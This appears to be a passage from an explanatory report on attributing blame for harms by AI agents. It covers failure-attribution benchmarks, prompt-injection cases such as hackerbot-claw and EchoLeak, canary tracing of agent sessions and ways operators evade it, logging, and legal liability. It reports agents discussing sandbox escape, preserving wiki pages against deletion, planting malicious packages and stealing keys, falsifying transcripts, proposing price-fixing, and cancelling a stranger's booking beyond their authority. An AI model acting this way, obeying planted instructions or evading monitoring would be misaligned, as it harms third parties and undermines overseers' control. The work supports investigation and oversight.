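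In 2025, GPT-4o named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once. It found the right step more often when it read the log one step at a time, but still only 14.2% of the time. The best 2026 result on the full benchmark appears to come from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), whose method maps how later steps used the results of earlier ones. With GLM-5.2, it found the right agent in 72.3% of runs and the right step in 52.7%. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) used another method and reached 69.6% and 46.2% with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

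This is great progress for debugging, but weak evidence for accusing anyone. More than a quarter of the accusations would name the wrong agent, and some of the others would be right only by luck. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found that GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of one set of runs but the right step in only 6.9%, and concluded that such a judge often blames the right agent for the wrong reason. Stronger models still show a gap. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 5, when simply prompted with logs from the benchmark's hand-built system, named the right agent 82% of the time and the right step 36% of the time. Long logs are harder still, and on runs averaging 156 steps, no method that Luo and colleagues tested found the exact step even 24% of the time.

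Scores are much higher when researchers plant the error. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the exact step in 90.9% of runs with a planted error but in only 27.1% of natural failures from another benchmark. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop, from 91.4% on planted errors to 45.4% and 33.3% on the two parts of Who&When. Such tools may therefore be better at finding one act of sabotage than at explaining a failure to which every agent contributed. However, both methods were trained on the same kind of planted errors they were tested on, and a real saboteur would try to make its actions look different.

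The natural failures may also lack a single right answer. The three experts who labelled Who&When spent 84 hours on it and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels. They judged what a correction would have achieved without rerunning the systems. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failures by single customer-service agents and could confirm a decisive step in only 66. In most of the others, the agent had given up while success was still possible. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that failures in groups look different from different perspectives, so a benchmark should accept more than one account. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that an agent is sometimes the wrong unit to blame, and that the correct verdict is "unresolved" when the evidence cannot separate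 the plausible causes. That seems right, and an investigator who has to name a culprit will often name the wrong one.

### Degrees of responsibility

The definition behind Who&When fails when a harm has more causes than were needed to produce it. If five agents overload a service that any four of them would have overloaded, correcting one agent's behaviour would not prevent the overload, so no step is decisive under that definition.

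Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with such cases by measuring how far an act was from being decisive. Let *k* be the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for the outcome to depend on this act. Then

degree of responsibility = 1 / (*k* + 1)

and an act that was not a cause at all scores 0. Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. One voter's change of mind would not have mattered. But if five of the others had voted the other way, the count would have been 6 to 5, and this voter could have reversed the result. So *k* is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate really wins by 6 to 5, every vote for the winner is decisive already, so *k* is 0 and the degree is 1.

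The same arithmetic applies to agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that each draw on a shared credit as their own task requires and together exhaust it. Suppose that five agents, working for five strangers, collect timetables from a small bus company's website. Each sends 30 requests a minute, and the site crashes above 100. Together they send 150. The site would still crash if one agent stopped, leaving 120 requests, but not if two stopped, leaving 90. Each agent becomes decisive once one other has stopped, so *k* is 1 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

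These numbers can't be used as shares of the cost of the damage, since five halves add up to two and a half. Using them that way would also make each agent less responsible when the victim is weaker. If the site crashed above 40 requests a minute, three other agents would have to stop before the last one mattered, and each agent's degree would fall to 1/4. However, according to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado found that the measure predicted how people assign responsibility to group members better than a simple test of whether each member made the difference.

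Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intention out of their measure of responsibility. If four of the agents want timetables and the fifth works for a rival bus company that wants the site offline, all five still score 1/2, because they sent the same requests. Their own example is a firing squad of ten in which one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The man who fired the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, although all ten did the same thing with the same purpose.

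Chockler and Halpern account for what people knew by defining an agent's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility it should have expected given its beliefs. Each marksman's degree of blame is 1/10. If one of the timetable agents thought it equally likely that the other four were running or that it was alone, its degree of blame is 1/4. This is the average of 1/2 if the others were running and 0 if it was alone, because its own 30 requests would have been harmless. The rival's agent would have the same degree of blame if it had the same beliefs, so a finding of intention needs separate evidence about what each agent was trying to achieve.

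### Replacing one agent and running the group again

Rerunning the group with one member changed can provide some of that evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends changing one component at a time and checking whether the failure follows it. *Dittany* (2026) mentions a tool called DoVer, which tests theories about who caused a failure: it intervenes in the system and runs it again.

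In two versions of the crash, five agents send a total of 150 requests a minute. In the lopsided group, one agent sends 90 and the other four send 15 each. In the even group, each agent sends 30.

| What the investigator changes | Lopsided group | Even group |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the suspect with an ordinary agent on the same task | 75: the site survives | 150: the site crashes |
| Replaces a different agent in the same way | 150: the site crashes | 150: the site crashes |
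| Switches the suspect off | 60: the site survives | 120: the site crashes |
| Switches the suspect and one other off | 45: the site survives | 90: the site survives |

The crash depends on the suspect only in the lopsided group. In the even group, five ordinary agents are enough to bring the site down, so the arrangement is harmful whoever takes part. If the suspect in the even group was hostile, it intended the harm, but the site would still have crashed had it been an ordinary agent.

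Even in the lopsided group, the suspect may only have had a bigger job. To find out, the investigator can keep the suspect and give every agent all the timetables in one file. This removes the reason to send more requests for an agent that came for timetables, but not for one that wants the site offline. The experiments with teams changed the arrangement and kept the same models, and the results improved, which is good evidence of a harmful arrangement. They support only half of this method, because neither study planted a hostile member to see whether replacing it would reveal it.

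A failure can disappear on a rerun by chance, which is a serious problem for anyone using reruns to find the cause. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed personal-assistant runs without changing anything, and the teams kept to the request in 45.5% of cases with Opus 5 and 30.3% with Sonnet 5. Letting only a team lead place the order gave about the same results, 47.4% and 29.4%. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages was a real improvement, with 73.1% and 62.3%. So an investigator who replaced a blameless Opus 5 agent could expect the failure to disappear almost half the time, and three times in a row about 9% of the time. Distinguishing 73% from 45% with reasonable confidence takes about 45 reruns of each version. That requires a lot of compute, because one run of an Opus 5 team in these experiments used 46 million tokens on average.

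Changing one agent at a time can also make every agent look blameless. In the even group, the site still crashes no matter which single agent the investigator switches off. Here *k* is a useful guide, because it is how many other agents have to change before the suspect's behaviour makes a difference. With five agents there are only ten pairs to try, but a large group has far too many combinations to test them all.

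The choice of replacement also matters, because any busy member looks harmful next to an agent that does nothing, while another copy of the same model may repeat the original's choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine identical agents with the same information, choosing between a service that could finish six jobs and one that could finish two. They could not see each other's choices. When all nine picked the larger service, they finished six jobs out of a possible eight. Each had made a sensible choice, and swapping one for another copy would probably have changed nothing. If each had picked the larger service with 81% probability, they would have finished 7.29 jobs on average.

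A hostile or reckless agent may do most of its damage by influencing other agents. If an investigator replaces that agent and reruns the incident from a point after the others have read its messages, they may still cause the harm. The rerun has to start before the suspect's first message, which requires a copy of every agent's state at that moment and access to every model involved. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had blocked access to the model that most of the attacking agents ran on.

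## Hijacked agents, unknown owners and the records that identify them

Replacing one agent and rerunning the group may show which agent did the damage. But that agent may have been following an outsider's orders, in which case its operator is a victim too.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as a single stream of text and cannot always distinguish between them. An agent that opens an email, web page or file containing an outsider's instructions may carry them out with all the access its operator has given it. The resulting harm looks to the victim like an attack by the operator.

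### An agent that tried to hijack other agents

In late February 2026, an account named hackerbot-claw began attacking software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Its profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, counted at least seven targets in ten days. In the worst attack, someone used a stolen credential to take over the repository of Trivy, a popular security scanner, and delete years of releases.

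Two of the targets used agents built on Claude to handle contributions from the public. Hackerbot-claw tried to make these agents harm their own projects by planting instructions in material they had to read. It told a reviewing agent to make unauthorised changes and post a false approval, and it told an agent at the software company Datadog to relabel every open report.

Both agents refused. In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper confirmed the Datadog agent's refusal from the job's output, where the agent wrote that the report was trying to manipulate it. At the other project, the agent posted reviews that warned of the planted instructions and said it had not followed them. Investigators could check this account because a separate summary preserved the agent's reasoning, which the ordinary log did not show. The unchanged files alone would not have proved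 that the agent refused, because the project's settings also barred it from changing them.

Agents do not always refuse an attacker's instructions. Hamsen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of hijacking Claude Opus 4.6 at least once, and a 40.7% chance with the older Sonnet 4.5. If the attempts on Opus 4.6 were independent, the attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within 280. Pillar Security describes another part of the same campaign, in which a planted prompt instructed developers' own AI assistants to work for the attacker. Any harm those assistants did would have appeared to come from the developers.

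### Hostile, hijacked or faulty?

The most useful record for telling these cases apart is a complete copy of what the model read, with the source of each part.

| Record | Hostile operator | Hijacked agent | Faulty agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's instructions | Ask for the harm, or for something that requires it | Harmless | Harmless, or mistaken |
| Other text the agent read | Need not mention the harm | Contains an outsider's orders, which the agent read before it changed course | May be wrong or incomplete, but gives no harmful orders |
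| Agent's reasoning | Treats the harm as its task | Cites the planted orders, or switches to a new task | Reveals a false belief, or never mentions the harm |
| Reruns without the suspect text | Harm continues | Harm mostly stops | Harm continues until someone repairs the fault |

An agent can also plan the harm by itself, as Claude Fable 5 did when it proposed fixing prices. Its reasoning and actions then contain a harmful plan, even though its instructions are harmless, no one has planted orders and nothing has broken.

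A failure can disappear on a rerun by chance, so an investigator should rerun the agent many times with the planted text and many times without it, and compare how often the failure occurs. A hostile operator could also plant orders on a web page, send its own agent there and claim that an outsider had hijacked it. To check for this, the investigator would need to know who wrote the page and why the agent visited it.

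Hackerbot-claw's targets had none of these records for hackerbot-claw itself, only its contributions, GitHub's audit logs and the output of their own systems. The campaign used a server that collected stolen credentials, which is good evidence that whoever ran the campaign wanted the break-ins. According to a message left on Trivy's page, the attacker had merely disabled a dangerous credential, but that does not explain the deleted releases.

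There is less evidence that the attacker was an agent. Robinson (2026) called the campaign autonomous in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, and Hamsen and colleagues also described the attacker as an AI agent. But a person could have written the profile, and the targets could not see what was running the account. Anthropic's records could have settled the question if the account really was using Claude and someone could find the right session among all the others.

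### Tracing an agent to an account

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to find the session behind an agent. A victim can see what the agent does but not which account is behind it. The vendor hosting the model can see the account and the text passing through the model, but not what the agent does elsewhere. Their method connects the agent's actions to the account by planting a canary, a distinctive signal that the agent will read and pass on to the model.

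Suppose an agent is harassing a shop's support desk. An authorised investigator, such as a police unit or a platform's abuse team, adds an unusual reference code to the shop's next reply and notes the time. The investigator then asks each vendor to look for that code in log entries made within a few minutes of the reply. If a vendor finds a match, it can identify the account and warn or suspend its owner, or preserve the evidence for a court.

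A code works well if the operator is not trying to hide. In tests with conversations and simulated hacking, Chocron and colleagues recovered every code that reached the model. Some codes didn't reach it, because agents often summarise a page before the model reads it.

An operator who wants to hide can have all incoming text rewritten, which destroys the code. The investigator then uses properties that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood or a page's subject and layout. Each property is common, so the investigator secretly picks several from a long list, and the vendor looks for sessions that contain most of them. In the main tests, the investigator planted five properties and the vendor required three or four.

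| | Web pages | Conversations | Simulated hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked sessions found, with no attempt to hide | 96.9% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Found after the operator rephrased everything | 96.2% | 83.1% | 92.9% |
| Found after the operator rewrote every listed property | 93.9% | 19.2% | 71.4% |
| Unmarked sessions matched by mistake | 10.6% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

When the investigator planted nine properties in a conversation, rewriting them all to avoid detection still left 84.7% of marked conversations detectable. The rewriting also more than doubled the length of the messages and lost over a quarter of the names and numbers in them, which a scammer's agent would probably need.

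A single match is reason to look at an account but not enough to punish its owner, because innocent conversations can also match. If 10,000 conversations were active during the search and one belonged to the harmful agent, a 1.5% false-match rate would produce about 150 innocent matches. A stricter setting would cut these to about 20 but find the right conversation only 79% of the time. The investigator could instead repeat the test with new properties. If the errors were independent, only about two innocent conversations would match both times.

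The method cannot trace an agent whose operator runs the model on their own computers, and it depends on an honest vendor. The investigator also has to predict what the agent will read next. The test conversations were synthetic, and the error rate for hacking comes from only 150 sessions. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

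Even a correct match identifies an account but doesn't show what its owner wanted. If an outsider hijacked the agent, though, the vendor's log should also contain the planted instructions, so the same search could help clear the owner.

### What to look for after an incident

Once investigators have found the right run, they still have to explain it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from fields such as aviation, where an accident usually has a chain of causes. They look for three kinds:

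- System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one task to the next: its training data and feedback, its training methods, its standing instructions, and the scaffolding, which is the software connecting the model to its tools.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular run. The request may have been vague, the tools may have given the agent too much access, or a web page may have contained planted orders.
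- Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. The term describes behaviour and does not assume a humanlike mind.

Their main example is EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. A malicious email could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The contextual factor was the email, and the system factor was scaffolding that caught neither the incoming instructions nor the outgoing data. The cognitive error is less clear. Copilot may have mistaken the instructions for the user's, or it may have recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Which error occurred could not be determined from public information, although the two may need different repairs.

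Ezell and colleagues ask for three sets of records to test such explanations. Activity logs contain all inputs and outputs of the model and the scaffolding, including the chain of thought. System documentation covers the system's exact version, training and recent changes. Tool records list what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access, what it tried, and the tool's state before and afterwards. Incident reports would contain the less sensitive parts, and developers would keep the rest for investigators. Serious cases might also justify giving investigators access to the model itself so that they could reconstruct the incident.

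The framework is better at explaining why an agent failed than at establishing whose aim the harm served. It has no category for a hostile operator, and it classifies an agent's attempt to manipulate a customer as a cognitive error. It would presumably classify Fable 5's price-fixing as a decision-making error, even though the model carried out its plan competently. Investigators should therefore ask about aims separately.

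### A minimum log for one sale

Suppose Karl tells his agent to sell his place in a pottery class for at least $30, and the agent sells it to Ines's agent for $5. The log below would let an investigator find out why. Most of the fields follow Ezell and colleagues' list. The shared sale number, the approvals and the seal are added here in case the two sides later disagree.

| Field | Entry for Karl's agent | Question it answers |
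|---|---|---|
| Shared sale number | 20418 | Which entry in the other agent's log describes this sale? |
| Time | 12:00:03, from a synchronised clock | What happened first? |
| Agent and run | Agent K7, run 5512 | Which copy of the agent acted? |
| Operator and principal | The operator's name and Karl's customer number | Who deployed the agent, and for whom? |
| Model and settings | Exact version, settings and random seed | Can an investigator rerun it? |
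| Instructions | "Sell for at least $30" | Did a person ask for this result? |
| Permissions | May sell this place and receive payment | Did the agent exceed its authority? |
| Text it read, with sources | Messages from Ines's agent; the class website | Did an outsider redirect it? |
| Reasoning | The full chain of thought | What did it expect, and what was it trying to do? |
| Messages and actions | Accepted an offer of $5 | What did it do? |
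| Tool results | Payment of $5 received, no errors | Did something break? |
| Approvals and alerts | None | Which people knew, and when? |
| Seal | A code calculated from the previous entry | Has anyone altered the log? |

If the instructions read "at least $3", Karl made a typing error. If the payment tool turned an offer of $50 into $5, the tool was faulty. If Ines's agent sent a message ordering Karl's agent to ignore its minimum price, the sale was a hijacking. Karl's log could not show where that order came from. The booking service that runs Ines's agent might have written it, or the agent might have devised it or picked it up elsewhere and passed it on. An investigator would also need her agent's log, where the shared sale number would identify the right entry.

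The reasoning field is useful, but the experiments with Mythos 5 showed that it is not always a reliable account of why an agent acted.

### Protecting the log and the people in it

The seal makes tampering visible using a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the entry it came from. Each entry contains the hash of the one before, so an altered entry no longer matches the entry after it. Somebody with complete control of the log could recalculate every hash, so each operator can send its latest hash to the other after every sale. Karl's operator could not then rewrite the $5 sale without contradicting a hash that Ines's operator holds.

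A seal cannot show that an entry was true when the agent wrote it. OpenAI's agents falsified some entries in their own transcripts, so the log should come from software that the agent cannot change. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical. Later that month, it reported that two researchers had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system during three weeks of testing.

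The agent's identifier also needs protection, because an agent can call itself anything. Ideally, the operator would issue the identifier and the vendor would confirm it. To protect Karl's privacy, it could be a code that only an authorised investigator can trace to his name.

Logs are useful only if they still exist when someone asks for them. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a violation of its rules. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to keep nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep logs for a standard period, extend that period after an incident, and store logs longer for riskier work, such as handling money.

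Keeping records longer puts more private information at risk, so the same authors recommend removing personal details from incident reports and giving fuller logs only to investigators. In Chocron and colleagues' method, the vendor searches its own logs, so the investigator never sees unrelated conversations. To protect trade secrets, investigators can work at the developer's offices or through a restricted connection. However, limiting who can see the evidence makes it harder for others to check the conclusion.

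### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logs only for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Companies that provide or deploy these systems must keep the logs for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 for most high-risk systems. An agent that trades places in pottery classes would not normally count as high-risk.

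Since August 2025, the Act has also required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Under a 2025 draft of the Act's code of practice, the reports would include the chain of events and an analysis of root causes, but Ezell and colleagues noted that the EU had not explained how to do one. The Act also exempts most research and testing before a product reaches the market, so it is unclear how far it covers agents that escape from a developer's own tests.

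California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York will give them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes the threshold in all three states as more than 50 deaths or injuries, $1 billion in damage, or deception that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. California's law also counts a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury.

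### A German wiki and RubyGems

Two incidents from the spring and summer of 2026 show how much falls below these thresholds. In late August, outside researchers looking for signs of unauthorised agents found thousands of messages on DSEWiki, a dormant German site for programmers. Agents using 3,700 names had posted about 18,000 messages, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). They shared test answers and discussed how to get around their restrictions and impersonate the site's moderators. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own.

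According to Willison's timeline, the agents started posting on 24 May, and a moderator began removing their messages on 2 June. On 19 June, agents noticed that somebody was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. Nearly all activity stopped on 22 June.

The backups are good evidence that some agents knew someone wanted their pages gone and decided to keep them anyway. Taking over the pages was a means of sharing information, so by the counterfactual test those agents intended the takeover, while the moderator's extra work was a side effect. An investigator can learn this from the wiki's public history, but not whether the agents thought they had permission to use the site.

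Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI had kept quiet about the incident for weeks. The company denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*. Fortune (2026) soon reported that the researchers had found more affected websites.

The other incident began on 11 May, when agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, where programmers share Ruby code. Its maintainers had to suspend new registrations, according to Kovacs (2026) in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*. Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. They had only the public packages as evidence, not the agents' chain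 of thought.

Willison (2026), commenting on their report, notes that many packages contained the letters "oai" in their names or author details, that the code looked as if a language model had written it, and that the agents were collecting similar files to the wiki agents by similar methods. Anyone could have added the letters, and many people use language models to write code. The resemblance to the wiki agents is stronger evidence. The wiki agents did not start posting until 13 days later, so an imitator could not have copied them.

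*OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the agents' tasks were benign. That may well be true, since many of the packages were collecting public documents from British government websites. But the reply covers only what OpenAI asked the agents to do. The agents also tried to steal users' access keys, and one agent described its own package as malicious in a comment. If the agents wanted the keys to gain more access, they intended the theft as a means to that end. Confirming that would require the transcripts.

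It is unclear whether OpenAI had connected its agents to the attack before Kitts and colleagues did. Willison points out that OpenAI had either failed to find the attack in its records or found it and not told RubyGems. A developer that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had none left to search by then.

Newsroom America reports that OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose either incident. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. State officials have instead used consumer protection laws to demand information from OpenAI, although legislators wrote those laws for companies that deceive their customers.

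A better rule would require a report whenever an agent enters or alters an outsider's system without permission, whatever the damage. This would produce many reports of trivial events, and companies might fear that each one would invite a lawsuit. But aviation regulators also collect reports of near misses, and RubyGems would have learned from a short confidential report whom to ask about its attackers. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have created a broader reporting duty, but the governor vetoed it.

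### METR's proposal for independent investigations

A developer that reports an incident to a regulator is still in charge of explaining what happened. On 28 July 2026, METR proposed that companies keep a record of incidents and that independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the questions METR wants investigators to answer. Some are about the behaviour: which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Others are about its causes, such as whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's remedy would address the cause.

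To answer these questions, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also have a model retrained without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion had much less access than this. They could not run the main model, and its training was outside their remit.

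METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing a narrower one first. Developers may also object that access to unreleased models and training data would expose their most valuable secrets, and that a model capable of breaking into other companies is dangerous to share. Investigators could reduce both risks by working at the developer's offices, but the developer would then have more control over them.

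A more serious objection is that the proposal depends on the developer's consent. In Common Dreams, the experts Arnold and Llerena point out that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, and that everyone who had examined it did so with OpenAI's permission. They call for a federal body that could compel companies to testify and hand over documents, and could work with outside experts such as METR. It could also investigate the company's own decisions, which METR's questions about models and training would not fully cover.

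A developer might delete its transcripts on schedule or lock away a dangerous model before investigators could use a legal power to compel evidence. Any law granting that power should therefore require developers to preserve both as soon as they learn of a serious incident, and to keep the model in a secure form that investigators can still run and test.

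## What each finding means for liability

Even if complete records show that an agent intended some harm, who pays for it depends on which legal claim the victim brings. Some claims require proof that a person meant the harm, while others require only that somebody was careless or supplied a defective product. A small Australian incident is a good case for comparing these claims, because the events were simple and several parties were involved.

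### The full fitness class

Australia's ABC News reported on 10 August 2026 that a gym member's AI assistant had interfered with the gym's booking system. The AI Incident Database entry *Andrew Bird*, named after the user, dates the incident to 30 April and identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for setting up personal agents (Bonk, *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, 2026).

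The agent first found a flaw that let it book classes further ahead than the gym allowed. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that it could book months too early, while PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* reports several weeks. Bird was also fourth on the waiting list for a full class. After he asked about moving up, the agent discovered that the system let one customer cancel another's reservation, and it removed the person in first place. It told Bird he was now third. When he asked it to undo the change, it said it couldn't.

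All of this comes from Bird. ABC's report is the best source because it quotes the agent's messages, but nobody has published the full transcript or the gym's records. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cybersecurity agency, issued a notice the next day that relied on ABC's report. Bird has since deleted his blog post about the incident and declined a BBC interview, and some readers doubt that it happened. The legal questions are the same either way, so the rest of this analysis takes his account as true.

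The accounts differ on what the man asked the agent. ABC reports that he asked whether it was possible to move to the top of the list, while Axios reports that he asked the agent to move him up. Asking what is possible authorises very little, whereas an instruction to move him up gives the agent some authority to act, although probably not to remove a stranger.

The agent's own aim is also uncertain, because its message described the removal as a test of the flaw but also mentioned Bird's new position. If it only wanted to know whether the flaw worked, the stranger's loss was a side effect of a risky experiment, since a refusal from the booking system would have answered the question just as well. If it wanted to move Bird up, it intended the loss as a means of doing so. Someone with the transcript could restart the agent just before the cancellation and tell it that the flaw was already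 confirmed. An agent that only wanted to test the flaw would then have no reason to cancel anything.

There are three versions of the case to compare.

| Legal route | Bird wanted the stranger removed | The agent chose to remove the stranger | A fault removed the stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer crime | Bird probably committed an offence | Probably nobody did | Nobody did |
| Negligence | The stranger has a stronger claim for deliberate harm | Depends on who should have foreseen it | Depends on who should have prevented it |
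| Agency law | Bird answers for what he ordered | Depends on whether the agent was doing his task | Depends on the same thing |
| Product liability | Weak, unless the agent should have refused | The choice may itself be a defect | The most straightforward claim |

### Computer crime

AustLII's *Computer-Based Crime* lists unauthorised access to or modification of restricted data among Australia's main federal computer offences. The prosecution has to prove that a person intended to cause the access or modification and knew that it was unauthorised. If Bird had told the agent to remove somebody from the list, both would be easy to prove. By his account, he learned of the removal afterwards and tried to reverse it, which is good evidence that he didn't intend it. A court can't convict the agent, because it is a program, even though it may well have known that it had no permission.

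A defence lawyer could also argue that the reservation was not restricted data, since the system let any customer cancel it. That argument is weaker if customers had to log in first. The early bookings are harder for Bird to defend. If he knew that the agent had got around the gym's limit and told it to carry on, a prosecutor would have evidence of both intention and knowledge.

American law has the same difficulty. In an advisory of 30 July, the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) wrote that a human who knowingly exploits an unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems commits a crime, but that the question is more complex when an agent does it. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. A few days after the advisory, the Ninth Circuit decided who counts as accessing the computer when an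 agent does the browsing.

The dispute was over Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon for its user. The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the Assistant off its site and then sued. A district judge granted Amazon an injunction in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit lifted it on 4 August.

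Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* that the user was accessing Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. The Assistant could not be the one accessing them because it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On the evidence so far, Perplexity was not accessing them either, because its servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The judges were also concerned that Amazon's reading of the statute could make ordinary shoppers accomplices to a federal crime.

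Stockopedia reported that another judge had asked at the hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The court did not have to answer, because Amazon's claim failed on the earlier question of access. Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

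The ruling helps developers but shifts scrutiny to users. That is harmless for a shopper who wanted the purchase and used her own account, but Bird would be at greater legal risk. If he ran OpenClaw on his own computer and Anthropic's servers only sent back the model's replies, his setup was much like Comet's, and an American court could treat him as the person who accessed the gym's system. A prosecutor would still have to prove that he did so intentionally and without authorisation. He was entitled to use his own account, and his request to undo the removal suggests that he never meant to interfere with anyone else's.

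Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the result could differ for a more autonomous agent, or for one whose developer's servers contact a website directly. The ruling also came at a preliminary stage, and Smith expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, such as tort (the law of civil wrongs).

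The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not fill the gap. Signed on 2 June, it directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization", which covers a criminal who sends an agent to steal data. The order affects which cases prosecutors pursue first, but it relies on existing statutes, and a president cannot remove their requirement of intention.

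### Negligence and the autonomous-agent defence

The person who lost a place can claim negligence without proving that Bird meant to cause the loss. They must show that somebody owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable harm, and so caused the loss. The possible defendants are Bird, Anthropic, whoever supplied OpenClaw, and the company whose booking software let customers cancel each other's reservations.

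In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested a rough formula for reasonable precautions. A defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose that one waiting-list request in 2,000 costs a stranger a place worth $40. The expected harm is 2 cents per request. If it costs the user 5 cents' worth of time to approve an action, a rule that he must approve every request costs more than it could save. But suppose the agent asks only before it changes somebody else's booking, which comes up in one request in 100. The cost falls to 0.05 cents per request, and leaving that precaution out looks careless.

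The formula has no term for the agent's aim. The aim can still affect *P*, because an agent that treats other people's bookings as obstacles will probably do so again, whereas repairing a fault may prevent it from recurring. The aim also affects which precaution would have worked.

Whether Bird should have foreseen the removal depends heavily on what he knew by then. If the agent had already told him that it had used a flaw to get around the booking limit, he had some warning that it would not respect the gym's other rules. The Australian Signals Directorate has since advised people to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to have a human approve their actions, particularly when other users may be involved. Someone who ignores that advice today will find it harder to call such an incident unforeseeable, but the advice dates from August, so it isn't evidence of what Bird should have known in April.

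Under California's AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* connects the law to a case in which Air Canada unsuccessfully argued that its customer service chatbot was a separate legal entity.

The law, in force since January 2026, still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and how much other parties were at fault (California Civil Code, 2025). If the gym had been in California, Bird could not have said "the agent did it, so I am not responsible", but he could have argued that no reasonable user would have expected the agent to do it. The two arguments use much the same facts, and a judge will sometimes struggle to separate them. But a defendant who makes the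 second has to persuade a jury that the harm was not predictable, which gets harder with every incident reported in the news.

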